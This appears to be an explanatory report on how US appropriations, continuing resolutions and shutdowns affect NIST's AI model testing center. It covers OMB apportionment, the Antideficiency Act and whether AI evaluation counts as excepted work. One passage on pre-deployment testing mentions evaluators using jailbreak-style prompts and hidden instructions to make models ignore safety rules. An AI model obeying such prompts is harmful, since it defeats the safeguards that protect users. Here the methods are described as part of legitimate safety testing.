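# Continuing resolutions, government shutdowns and federal testing of AI models in the United States

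## How a federal testing laboratory gets its money

Most agencies of the United States government run on money that Congress grants one year at a time. Each grant is made through an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit a stated amount of federal money for stated purposes during a stated period. The budget year starts on 1 October. If Congress has not passed new appropriations by then, it can pass a continuing resolution (CR), a temporary appropriation that usually keeps agencies at the previous year's rate and terms until a set date. If it passes neither, funding lapses and much of the government shuts down.

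The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards laboratory of the Department of Commerce, depends on this calendar. It has about 2,700 positions and does research on subjects from fire to quantum physics. It also houses a small center, best known as CAISI, that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, some of them before the public can use them. When that testing slows or stops, the cause may be a missed budget deadline, a small budget, staff departures or orders from political superiors. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how money gets from Congress to a test.

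### One budget year

The fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Basic Federal Budgeting Terminology* (2012). Fiscal 2027 therefore began on 1 October 2026, but work on it started long before. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a slide deck from the institute's budget and policy offices, shows three budgets on one year's timeline. NIST is still deciding how to spend the current year's money while Congress debates the next year's budget and the administration starts on the one after that.

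NIST begins each budget by sending a request to the Department of Commerce, which fits it to the department's priorities and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The President then sends the whole federal budget to Congress. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* put the request at $853.9 million. Congress can disregard any or all of the request.

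Congress funds NIST through the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, one of twelve annual appropriations bills. A House subcommittee approved its version for fiscal 2027 on 30 April 2026, and the full Appropriations Committee approved it on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Two days later the committee sent the bill to the full House as H.R. 8845, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). The committee proposed $1,299.8 million for NIST, one and a half times the request. The Senate's appropriators did not publish their own text until 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Both chambers must pass the same text before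 the President can sign it.

Passing an appropriations bill can take a long time. The fiscal 2026 bill passed the House on 8 January 2026 and the Senate on 15 January, and became law on 23 January, according to Legilist's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). By then, nearly a third of the fiscal year was over. None of the twelve fiscal 2027 bills had become law by 30 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

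The laboratory cannot spend its appropriation as soon as the act is signed. OMB must first make the funds available, and Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* counts this delay among the main uncertainties for agencies and contractors. NIST also draws up a spending plan that breaks down the appropriation by program. The executive branch reviews the plan before it goes to Congress. This step matters more to a small center than to NIST as a whole, because Congress does not give the center a separate appropriation. The legal wording that NIST proposed for fiscal 2027 provides a single sum of $729,159,000 for its entire laboratory account. Most of the directions for dividing the money are in an explanatory statement that accompanies the act. For fiscal 2026, Congress told every agency in the bill to follow that statement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce,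 Justice and Science bill*.

The agency uses an appropriation by incurring obligations, which are binding commitments to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Budget Authority* explains that employing staff, signing a contract and submitting a purchase order all count as obligations. The payment itself, called an outlay, may follow much later. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) distinguishes appropriations, obligations and outlays as money provided, money committed and money used. The figures for one program in one year can differ a good deal depending on which of the three a writer uses.

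Agencies need a law to fund them from 1 October. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* lists three kinds: regular bills, supplemental appropriations that add money during the year, and CRs. For fiscal 2027 Congress chose a CR, which the House cleared on 1 September 2026 (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*) and President Trump signed the next day. It expires on 11 December, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, judged that another CR would most likely follow. Under a CR, most programs continue at the old rate and generally cannot start anything new. Without new funding, a lapse could begin on 12 December, and agencies would furlough some employees (put them on temporary unpaid leave) while others kept working on tasks that the law excepts.

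### How long the money lasts

Appropriations differ in how long an agency has to commit, or "obligate", them. One-year money expires if the agency has not obligated it by 30 September. Multi-year money stays available for a longer fixed period. Congress labels no-year money as available "until expended". NIST's 2027 request uses this wording for its laboratory account, so NIST can carry over any money it has not obligated by the end of September into the next year.

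According to Mondaq, activities with multi-year or no-year money may continue after annual funding lapses, so a shutdown's effect on a laboratory depends partly on how much money it has left. NIST entered fiscal 2026 with $81.0 million of unobligated laboratory money. At the previous year's rate of obligations ($843.9 million), that would last about five weeks.

Individual programs differ widely from the average. NIST's budget line for AI, which includes CAISI, had an appropriation of $51.0 million in fiscal 2025, and NIST obligated $38.2 million. For fiscal 2026 NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million on AI against $56.0 million of new money, which implies carryover of about $14 million, or more than four months of AI spending at the 2025 pace. This balance may be a useful reserve, or it may be a sign that NIST could not commit its money in time. The staffing figures give some support to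 the second reading, since the AI line had 81 positions in fiscal 2025 but only 67 full-time equivalents of actual work. The budget tables do not show how much of the balance belonged to CAISI, so one cannot assume that the center had four months of money in reserve.

### NIST's three accounts and its inflated total

Congress funds NIST through three main accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) pays for the laboratories, including all the AI work. Industrial Technology Services (ITS) supports manufacturers, mostly through the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership. Construction of Research Facilities (CRF) pays for building and repair. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from Gates and Szakal.

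| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRS: NIST's laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| STRS: earmarks | none | 405.3 | none | 274.6 |
| ITS | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| CRF: NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| CRF: earmarks | none | 257.9 | none | none |
| All three accounts | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
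| The same, less earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |

Earmarks are sums that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects. Official documents call them Community Project Funding or Congressionally Directed Spending. According to Federal Budget IQ, only non-profit recipients with a clear connection to the agency's mission qualify, and the member has to disclose the recipient. The money passes through NIST's accounts and counts toward its total funding, but it does not pay for NIST's research or building repairs.

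Earmarks greatly distort the changes in NIST's budget from year to year. The headline budget grew by 60 percent between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, but without earmarks it grew by about 2 percent. All of that smaller increase went to buildings, while laboratory funding fell by $13.3 million. Part of the headline increase arose because the full-year CR for 2025 left no room for earmarks. Earmarks also make the cut requested for 2027 look larger. It is more than half on the headline figures but 28 percent without earmarks. The headline total of $1,847.1 million is therefore not a useful measure of whether money for AI testing is growing or shrinking.

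*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, less than 1 percent of the total even with earmarks excluded.

### The center and its three names

The Biden administration set up the center inside NIST in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under the President's executive order on AI. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. It stayed within NIST. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators.

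The center's third name came from a government-wide change in vocabulary. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes an executive order of late September 2026 that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. For now, the order defines the new term as the technologies that the law already calls AI. By 30 September, NIST's general page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* (2017). By 12 October, a Reuters report in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the center's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

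The center's official mission barely changed with its latest name. Its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list of duties nearly word for word, with "SI" for "AI". The center is to be the main government contact for companies that want their models tested. It evaluates models for capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, looks for hidden backdoors in them, helps write voluntary standards and represents American interests abroad. Its published work includes assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NIST's news list also includes guidance, published under the new name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

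CAISI's access to unreleased American models depends on voluntary agreements with their developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and the center has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased.

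### What a test before release requires

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A pre-deployment evaluation tests such a model for dangerous capabilities or weaknesses before its public release. In cybersecurity, for example, evaluators use both automated tests and human experts to measure how well a model finds software vulnerabilities and writes code to exploit them. They also try to break the model's defenses with prompts designed to make it ignore its safety rules or with instructions hidden in material it reads.

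This work takes specialists who are scarce and expensive. In December 2025, NIST appealed for AI research engineers, cyber experts, biosecurity experts and structural biologists in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The 2027 request would add 34 posts, including five AI evaluations scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations, mostly at salaries between about $144,000 and $169,000. NIST counts the 34 posts as only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because it expects filling them to take time, even if the money comes on time.

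Salaries and benefits make up a little under a third of the requested $16.1 million increase. The rest would go mainly to research contracts, outside services, equipment, and communications and utilities. The tests need a lot of computing, because evaluators have to run a model through long tasks many times, but the breakdown has no separate line for it, so its cost must fall under those headings. Under a CR, the center keeps paying its current staff, but new posts and contracts may have to wait for the full-year act and the spending plan. A CR therefore probably does more to slow the center's growth than to stop tests already under way, while a lapse could do both.

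CAISI also needs access to the models, which depends only partly on money. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The ordinary versions would refuse many of the requests that evaluators need to try. Versions with weaker safeguards need tight security. The agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part, so a test can depend on cleared staff and working facilities in more than one department.

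Finally, the developer has to leave time for the test in its release schedule. It sets the launch date, and a voluntary arrangement doesn't require it to wait while Congress debates funding or NIST finishes a spending plan. The agreements also allow CAISI to assess a model after release, but by then the public already has the model, with any flaws the developer could have fixed beforehand.

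## What agencies may and may not do under a continuing resolution

By 2022 the federal government had operated under continuing resolutions (CRs) in all but three of the previous 46 years, according to *Federal Budget*, a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. GAO counted 47 CRs between fiscal 2010 and fiscal 2022, lasting from one day to 176 days. Congress often passes several in a year, each extending the one before. CRs funded agencies for an average of almost five months per fiscal year in the years covered by the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2019).

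A CR alone is therefore a poor explanation for work that stopped in one year and continued in others. It may still slow a program or keep it small. The size of the effect depends partly on what the law forbids and partly on what agencies choose to postpone.

### The standard clauses

The CR in force until 11 December 2026 follows the usual pattern. Its text in the Congressional Record (2026) opens with 15 sections that the House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists as standard. Another 42 sections follow, most of them for particular programs. The House's earlier draft, which would have lasted only until 4 December, had 13.

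Section 101 provides the money without specifying dollar amounts. Agencies may continue what they were doing in fiscal 2026 at the rate for operations, meaning the yearly funding level in the 2026 acts, and under the conditions Congress attached to those acts.

Section 104 bans new starts, meaning that agencies may not use CR money to begin or resume a project that had no funding or authority in fiscal 2026. A program that first appears in the 2027 bill therefore has to wait. OMB's *Section 123—Apportionments Under Continuing Resolutions* (2025), a chapter of the budget manual Circular A-11, explains that an activity is not a new start if the agency had authority for it last year but didn't carry it out. The Defense Department has a stricter rule, which also bars it from raising production rates above the 2026 level. The CR sets no such limit on civilian agencies that want to expand existing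 work.

Section 110 requires agencies to take only the most limited funding action that will keep existing projects going. Section 109 bars programs that normally pay out most of their money at the start of the year, such as large grant programs, from doing so. Both clauses protect Congress's freedom to choose a lower final amount. Neither defines "most limited", and OMB's instruction to operate "at a minimal level" until full-year money arrives is hardly more precise. Managers have to work out for themselves whether they can fill a vacancy or renew a contract.

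A CR can also end before its expiration date. Under section 106, the money for a project stops as soon as Congress enacts a full-year appropriation for it, or enacts the relevant full-year act without providing for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, the previous CR was set to run for 80 days, from 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026, but the full-year act that funds NIST replaced it for that agency a week early. Agencies then charge everything they spent under the CR to the new appropriation, so CR money does not add to the year's budget.

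Congress writes exceptions, known as anomalies, for programs that can't operate on these terms. Some raise the yearly rate. The current CR, for example, adds $75.8 million a year for the Indian Health Service to staff and run new or enlarged facilities. Others let an agency spend faster without raising the yearly rate, as the Census Bureau may do to keep building and testing its systems for the 2030 census. A few lift the ban on new starts, including one that allows the Treasury to prepare for a G7 summit. Two of NIST's sister agencies in the Department of Commerce, the Census Bureau and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, received anomalies, but NIST did not.

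Agencies request anomalies through OMB, which asks for their needs at least three months before the fiscal year starts and may give them only a week to answer. If the first CR expires by the end of January, OMB asks again before the deadline, sometimes with 24 hours' notice. In November 2026, OMB sent Congress a list that included $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis program, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). A small testing center would have to convince NIST, the Department of Commerce and OMB before Congress saw its case. Anomalies are therefore one way the administration's priorities can affect a process that otherwise looks mechanical.

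### How OMB releases the money

Agencies can't draw the full yearly rate on 1 October. OMB first has to apportion the money, which means releasing a stated amount for a stated period. Under a short CR it does this for most accounts with a single bulletin and a simple formula:

money released = yearly rate × days covered by the CR ÷ days in the year

OMB calculates the annual rate for operations from last year's appropriation. It subtracts cuts to the account that recur under the CR, adds or subtracts transfers that the law requires, and applies any across-the-board change. In OMB's example, an account with a $100 million appropriation loses $50 million to a recurring cut and $30 million to a required transfer, so its rate for operations is $20 million.

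Suppose a program has its own account, a rate of $100 million and no such adjustments. The current CR covers 72 days, from 1 October to 11 December, or 19.73 percent of the year, so OMB would release $19.73 million. If Congress then extended the CR by 110 days, to 31 March, OMB would release another 30.14 percent, bringing the total to $49.87 million by the middle of the fiscal year.

OMB releases each share as a lump sum, so the program doesn't have to ration it by the day, but large bills that fall due early are a problem. Suppose the program spends $60 million a year on staff and $12 million on a computing contract that it renews every October. Staff cost about $11.8 million during the 72 days, which leaves $7.9 million for everything else. That covers 72 days of computing, at about $2.4 million, but not the full-year contract. OMB grants exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances,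 and a preference for signing full-year contracts in October doesn't qualify. The program has to split the contract and may have to amend it each time Congress extends the CR.

The formula applies to a whole account, and OMB does not require an agency to give each program inside it the same 19.73 percent. NIST's laboratories share one account, so NIST could give AI testing more or less than that percentage in the autumn and offset the difference at another laboratory, as long as it obeyed the 2026 conditions over the year. A slowdown at CAISI during a CR might therefore reflect a choice inside NIST, even when the account is receiving its normal share.

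### The ban, the flat budget and the cautious manager

Three things limit new work under a CR, and people often confuse them. The first is the legal ban on new starts. If a laboratory already tests AI models, evaluating another model presumably continues an existing activity. A grant program or testing facility that Congress authorizes and funds for the first time in the 2027 bill would be a new start. Some cases are less clear. If a center takes up a new kind of threat, whether that counts as a new start depends largely on how broadly the agency described its work the year before.

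The second effect is that a program can be allowed to grow but have no money to do so. If one of the hypothetical program's engineers leaves, last year's rate still covers that salary, so the program can pay a successor. The salary for an additional engineer has to come from elsewhere in the account. Posts that exist only in a budget request, like the 34 that NIST wants for its AI center, have no new money until Congress provides it. Under a short CR, the wait may last only a few months.

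The third effect is that managers become cautious, because they don't know how much they will have for the year and a wrong guess does more harm the longer the CR lasts. Suppose the invented program spends at exactly the CR's pace and then learns its final amount. The table shows how much its daily spending has to change for the rest of the year.

| Final amount for the year | Full-year act comes after 72 days | Full-year act comes after 182 days |
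|---|---|---|
| $120 million | 25 percent faster | 40 percent faster |
| $100 million | no change | no change |
| $86 million | 17 percent slower | 28 percent slower |

The case in the last row is plausible. Both the President's request and the House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would cut NIST's laboratory funding by about 14 percent from its 2026 level. A director who spent at the full CR rate through March could then have to run the laboratories at just over 70 percent of that rate.

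If an agency has committed more than its final appropriation, OMB tells it to do everything possible to get back under that amount, including returning purchases for a refund and canceling grants and undelivered orders. OMB normally expects this to succeed, but an agency that still falls short charges the excess to the CR. These instructions give a careful manager good reason to limit commitments during a CR, particularly in hiring, since an agency can return equipment far more easily than it can dismiss someone it hired during the CR.

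None of the standard clauses forbids hiring. Section 112, the personnel clause, protects current employees. It allows OMB to release money for pay faster than the formula would, if an agency would otherwise have to furlough staff and has already cut or deferred its other administrative costs. The yearly rate stays the same, so an agency that uses this relief has less left for later.

An agency under a CR can fill a vacancy with money it already has, and it can add posts to an existing program if it finds savings in the same account. If it stops hiring altogether, that is a choice, perhaps made out of reasonable caution about the final budget and perhaps for other reasons. An administration can also freeze hiring by a separate order, with or without a CR, so the date of a hiring pause alone doesn't show why it happened.

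### What flat money buys when pay and prices rise

A CR usually keeps funding at the previous year's dollar amount. If pay and prices rise by 3 percent, a program with $100 million can buy only what about $97 million bought the year before.

If a program keeps all its staff, the loss falls on the rest of its budget. Assume again that the invented program spends $60 million on staff and $40 million on contracts, equipment and everything else. After a 3 percent pay rise, the same staff cost $61.8 million, which leaves $38.2 million. Prices have risen too, so that sum buys only as much as $37.1 million did a year earlier, a loss of about 7 percent. To protect its contracts and equipment instead, the program would have to cut about one job in twenty.

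Flat funding strains a program more the longer it continues. After three years of 3 percent increases, a program that kept all its staff would have 21 percent less purchasing power for everything else. At an AI testing center, the loss would fall on the budget for computing and outside experts.

Inflation does little damage during a single 72-day CR. The hypothetical program would need about $20.3 million to buy what $19.7 million bought a year earlier, and Congress can make up the difference in the full-year act. The loss of purchasing power matters mainly when funding stays flat for a year or more, and it is the same whether that happens under CRs or regular appropriations.

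CRs also carry earlier decisions forward. The current CR prolongs the fiscal 2026 cut to NIST's laboratories, which Congress made in a regular appropriations act. Similarly, a CR can prolong CAISI's small budget but is not the original reason for it.

### Short CRs and full-year CRs

Congress sometimes gives up on a regular bill and instead uses a CR to fund agencies until 30 September. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 measures enacted since fiscal 1977 that contained such full-year CRs for at least one regular bill. It notes that some from the 1980s included the complete text of certain regular bills, so agencies under them received newly written budgets. The full-year CRs for fiscal 2007, 2011 and 2013 covered most of the regular bills, and Congress used a full-year CR again for fiscal 2025.

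A full-year CR removes most of the uncertainty. OMB apportions the money by the same process as a regular appropriation instead of a few weeks' worth at a time, so agencies know their total and can sign contracts for the rest of the year. But the restrictions last longer. Without specific exceptions, new programs, funding increases and earmarks do not take effect that year, as Mondaq notes.

Whether a CR hurts a program depends on what the program would have received otherwise. A full-year CR in fiscal 2027 would give NIST's laboratories more than either the President's request or the House committee's bill, since both propose cuts. But NIST's AI center, one of its fastest-growing parts, would not get the increase NIST requested for it unless Congress wrote an exception or NIST moved funds from other work.

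Short CRs also carry the risk that Congress will let them expire without a replacement. Agencies then lose access to any CR money they have not yet committed. According to OMB, this applies even in accounts whose money normally remains available until spent, such as NIST's laboratory account. During a lapse, NIST could still use that account's carryover from earlier full-year acts, but not its uncommitted CR money from the autumn.

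This rule gives managers a reason to commit money early, despite the general advice to hold back. If an agency has fully funded a contract before the deadline, work on it may continue during a lapse, but the agency can't use money it has saved. A manager's choice probably depends on whether a lapse or a lower final budget looks more likely.

### What agencies report

Much of the evidence on the effects of CRs comes from agencies' own accounts. GAO's *Continuing Resolutions* (2009) examined ten years of CR provisions and their effects on selected agencies. According to Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2009), GAO studied six agencies and found that uncertainty limited managers' options and added to their workload. CRs in the preceding three decades had lasted between 1 and 157 days, averaging about three months.

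GAO studied the subject again in 2022 with a smaller group of three programs, one each at the Departments of Agriculture, Education, and Health and Human Services. It relied mainly on discussions with the program offices, as Government Executive (2022) reported. Officials told GAO that they had traveled less and had spent time preparing for possible shutdowns. Hiring plans often slowed or stopped, according to Federal News Network. But GAO found that all three agencies continued to provide services without major disruptions.

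These findings are believable and fit what one would expect from the clauses, but they give little indication of the size of the effect. Interviews can show that officials delayed hiring during a CR, but not how many weeks the CR added or whether the vacancy would have stayed open anyway. Officials also have some reason to blame Congress for delays that began in the personnel office. And because nearly every year includes a CR, there are few normal years to compare. A study that followed the same offices through years with short and long CRs, counting hires and contract awards each month, would be more informative.

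GAO's three programs are also not much like a testing laboratory. All serve people with low incomes or in underserved communities, and one provides rental assistance in rural areas. A laboratory that competes with AI companies for engineers may lose a good candidate while it waits for a budget, but it may also have more carryover funding to draw on. The 2022 study provides no evidence about which difference matters more.

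Agencies have adapted to CRs, which is evidence against the more pessimistic accounts. In testimony quoted by the Concord Coalition, a federal budget policy group, GAO's Heather Krause said that agencies had moved contract and grant cycles to later in the fiscal year to avoid repeating work. GAO's wider review of its reports from 2009 to 2016, summarized in ExecutiveGov's *GAO*, found that agencies had also postponed recruitment. Jeff Arkin of GAO told Federal News Network that CRs had become common enough for agencies to plan around them.

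Adaptation also makes the disruption from late funding harder to see. An agency that signs its contracts every spring will report little disruption when Congress is late, since it has already built the delay into its schedule. It may keep signing them in spring even when Congress finishes on time. Waiting also leaves fewer months to do the work. If the invented program held back all its new contracts until the end of March, it would have six months to award them instead of twelve. Contractors can face delayed solicitations and stop-and-start work, according to Mondaq. Grant recipients have to plan their year without knowing how much they will get, as Arkin pointed out.

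Many programs can tolerate delays under a continuing resolution, because a grant that arrives in April is still useful. But a testing center that puts off adding computing capacity until April has to test a model released in November with the computers and staff it already has.

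## What must stop in a shutdown, and how NIST fared in 2013 and 2018–19

If a continuing resolution expires and Congress has passed nothing to replace it, the Antideficiency Act may require a testing center to send its staff home. The Act is a group of statutes that Congress began to enact in 1870. Agencies mostly stayed open during funding lapses until 1980, when the Attorney General adopted the reading of the Act that led to shutdowns.

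### The Antideficiency Act

Agencies once often spent a year's appropriation in a few months and then asked Congress for more. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns* (2026) gives the example of the Navy Department, which spent its money for fiscal 1905 in less than six months. It had spent $500,000 on gun sights without authorization, using funds ordinarily used to maintain ships. Congress could pay or let the work stop, and it often paid. It passed the Act to try to avoid being put in that position.

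The Antideficiency Act's central rule is that no federal officer or employee may commit the government to a payment before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law authorizes it. The rule covers salaries because the government owes them as soon as the work is done. A supervisor who lets staff keep working during a lapse therefore breaks the Act, even if payday is two weeks away.

Working for free doesn't get around this. In 1884, temporary workers at the Indian Office, which had no money to pay them, asked Congress for their wages. Congress paid, but it banned agencies from accepting "voluntary services" in future. The ban covers people who might later ask for pay, and people whose salary is fixed by statute cannot waive that salary. A furloughed NIST engineer on a statutory salary therefore may not finish an evaluation at home without pay.

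The ban has an exception for "emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property". In 1990 Congress narrowed the exception by adding that "ongoing, regular functions of government" don't qualify unless suspending them would imminently threaten life or property. Employees who violate the Act risk suspension or dismissal. If the violation is willful, they also face a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both, according to the Department of Justice. A manager who is unsure whether a task may continue therefore has a personal reason to stop it.

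### How funding gaps became shutdowns

Six funding gaps of 8 to 17 days occurred between fiscal 1977 and fiscal 1980, and none led to a shutdown, according to a table in *Government shutdowns hamper progress in materials research* (2019). OMB told agencies to avoid hiring, new grants and nonessential travel, but employees kept working, and Congress generally approved the spending afterward. GAO did the same when its own funding lapsed in October 1979.

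In March 1980 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, concluded that this practice violated the Act, but he also thought that Congress did not want agencies to close. Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti found these two views inconsistent. In the Department of Justice's *Applicability of the Antideficiency Act Upon a Lapse in an Agency's Appropriation* (1980), he argued that an agency either has legal authority to operate or does not. He took Congress's habit of approving the spending afterwards as evidence against the agencies, because Congress would not need to approve spending that was already lawful. An unwritten exception for salaries would also undermine the Act's purpose, which is to have Congress decide what the government buys and how much it spends.

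Civiletti allowed agencies to spend only what they needed to close in an orderly way, even if continuing to work would eventually save money. He also announced that the department would prosecute future violations in appropriate cases, but not past ones. Within a week, the Federal Trade Commission closed because of a funding lapse that lasted less than a day. It was apparently the first federal agency to close in a budget dispute.

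The opinion dealt with one agency that had claimed no emergency duties, and more detailed guidance was soon needed. By the end of September 1980, Congress had passed only two of the 13 regular appropriations bills then in use. Employees did not know whether to come to work, according to GAO's *Funding Gaps Jeopardize Federal Government Operations* (1981), and Congress passed a stopgap a few hours into the new fiscal year. President Carter asked for a closer analysis, and Civiletti provided it in the Department of Justice's *Authority for the Continuance of Government Functions During a Temporary Lapse* (1981).

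This second opinion is the basis of the rules agencies still use. It sets two conditions for emergency work. There must be a "reasonable and articulable connection" between the task and the safety of life or the protection of property, and some reasonable likelihood that delay would compromise either. In support, Civiletti noted that the 1884 law referred to a "sudden emergency" involving the "loss" of life or "destruction" of property, and that Congress adopted milder terms in 1950. He also cited a neighboring provision with the same wording, under which budget officials had for 30 years accepted activities such as FBI criminal investigations and aircraft accident inquiries.

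The Justice Department has since become somewhat stricter. In 1981 it was enough that delay would compromise safety "in some degree", but by 1995 the department required that it do so "in some significant degree". In a memo that the White House circulated that year, the department maintained that the 1990 amendment had not changed the earlier analysis but had, if anything, made clear that the exception was narrow.

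### Furloughed, excepted and exempt

Civiletti also recommended that each agency describe its emergency functions in writing for OMB. OMB now requires a full contingency plan, which agencies update at least every two years. The Department of Commerce's *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* (2023) shows how the system worked at NIST's parent department before 2025.

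An agency first checks whether a task still has funding. If it does, the task is exempt, and the people doing it keep working and getting paid. The funding must be meant for that kind of work, so NIST can't, for example, use leftover construction funds to test AI models unless a law allows the transfer.

Officials sometimes stretch this rule. In October 2025 the Defense Department apparently paid troops from unspent research funds. According to White House talking points, the funds became available for this purpose because the specific account for military pay had lapsed. The Congressional Research Service could not identify any earlier Attorney General or Comptroller General who had endorsed that argument.

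If a task's funding has lapsed, the agency asks whether the law still allows the task. Staff on these "excepted" tasks must work but receive no pay until the lapse ends. The agency furloughs everyone else. GAO insists that agencies must judge the activity, not the job title, so one employee may be excepted for two days of urgent work and furloughed for the rest of the week.

Commerce's 2023 plan used five grounds for continuing work. Its summary listed 8,301 of the department's 52,507 employees for retention, about one in six.

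| Ground for continuing | Commerce employees | Example at NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Money other than the current year's annual appropriation (exempt) | 1,256 | Subsidies and research under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which supports semiconductor manufacturing |
| Express authority in a law | 0 | None listed |
| Authority that another law necessarily implies | 493 | The director's salary |
| The President's constitutional duties | 162 | Representing the country in international standards bodies |
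| Protecting life and property | 6,390 | Monitoring the research reactor, repairing equipment, keeping the national time standard |

Under the plan, most research at NIST was to stop, because delaying scientists' measurements by two months rarely endangers anyone, however much it harms their work. Technicians could still maintain instruments that nobody was allowed to use for experiments, because an unattended reactor or a failing cooling system might endanger people and the equipment is government property. NIST's cybersecurity operations and its National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of software flaws, were also to continue.

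The department planned to notify employees about two business days before a possible lapse. On the first working day after funding lapsed, furloughed employees would have up to four hours to secure their files, cancel meetings and set out-of-office messages. They would then lose access to buildings, laptops and remote connections. Contractors could continue only if they supported excepted work, or if they needed neither daily federal oversight nor access to federal facilities and systems. Supervisors could recall people if an excepted need arose.

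For an AI laboratory, those rules on access may matter as much as the rules on pay. A contractor with prepaid computing time could in principle keep a long test running. But if the model is hosted on a government system or a federal scientist has to approve each stage, the test stops when the furlough begins.

### Could testing an AI model count as protecting life or property?

Commerce wrote its 2023 shutdown plan before NIST had an AI testing center, so the plan does not address whether AI testing could continue. Its 2025 plan made an exception for CAISI. The Act would probably support an exception for some of the center's work, depending on the model, the release date and what anyone would do with the result.

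In a favorable case, a government test of an AI model would likely meet both of the Justice Department's conditions. For example, a developer might plan to release a model in ten days when early results suggest that it could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen. Only government experts with classified knowledge can judge how serious the help is, and the developer has agreed to hold back the release if they find a real danger. The test is plainly linked to human life, and even a short delay would mean the model was released before anyone had checked it.

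The argument is weaker if the release is four months away, because the test can wait. It is also weaker if the company or an outside laboratory can run the same test, because a pause at NIST then does less harm. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so the government can't assume that a bad result would stop a release. If the developer will go ahead whatever the result, the test protects people only if someone else can act on it, for example by warning hospitals or patching software.

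The 1990 amendment is a further obstacle for a center that routinely tests models. Writing voluntary standards, improving test methods and assessing models that have been public for months all look like regular functions. Under GAO's approach, the department would have to separate urgent evaluations from this work, even where the same few people do both.

Cybersecurity raises a separate difficulty because GAO counts as "property" only what the government owns or is responsible for. It accepted the National Zoo's animals as property, but not the fish that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) tried to protect with catch limits during the 2018–19 lapse. On that reading, a model that can break into private companies' networks does not threaten property under the Act, so evaluators would have to show a danger to federal systems or to human life, such as an attack on a hospital.

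A similar limit applies to any unreleased model that NIST holds for a developer. GAO agreed that during a lapse the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could guard tax returns containing checks, but not that it had to process the checks to keep them safe. By the same logic, NIST could secure the model, but that would not entitle it to test the model.

There are also reasonable arguments for a wider exception. Officials long accepted aircraft accident investigations as work that concerns the safety of life, even though these investigations take place after the crash and protect future passengers. If the government may keep cataloging software flaws during a lapse, it could arguably also test whether a new model can exploit them. The exception would cover computing time as well as evaluators' salaries, since Civiletti reasoned that a law allowing the government to use firefighters must also allow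 it to supply water and fire trucks.

The department may not need the emergency exception. Its 2023 plan let NIST continue "certain programs protecting national security" under the President's constitutional duties, and CAISI's official mission centers on national security threats. NIST could also use unspent money from earlier years or from another agency that still has funds. The executive branch has also claimed that an agency without funds may continue work that a funded agency needs. GAO rejected that claim after the National Archives published documents for other agencies during the 2018–19 lapse.

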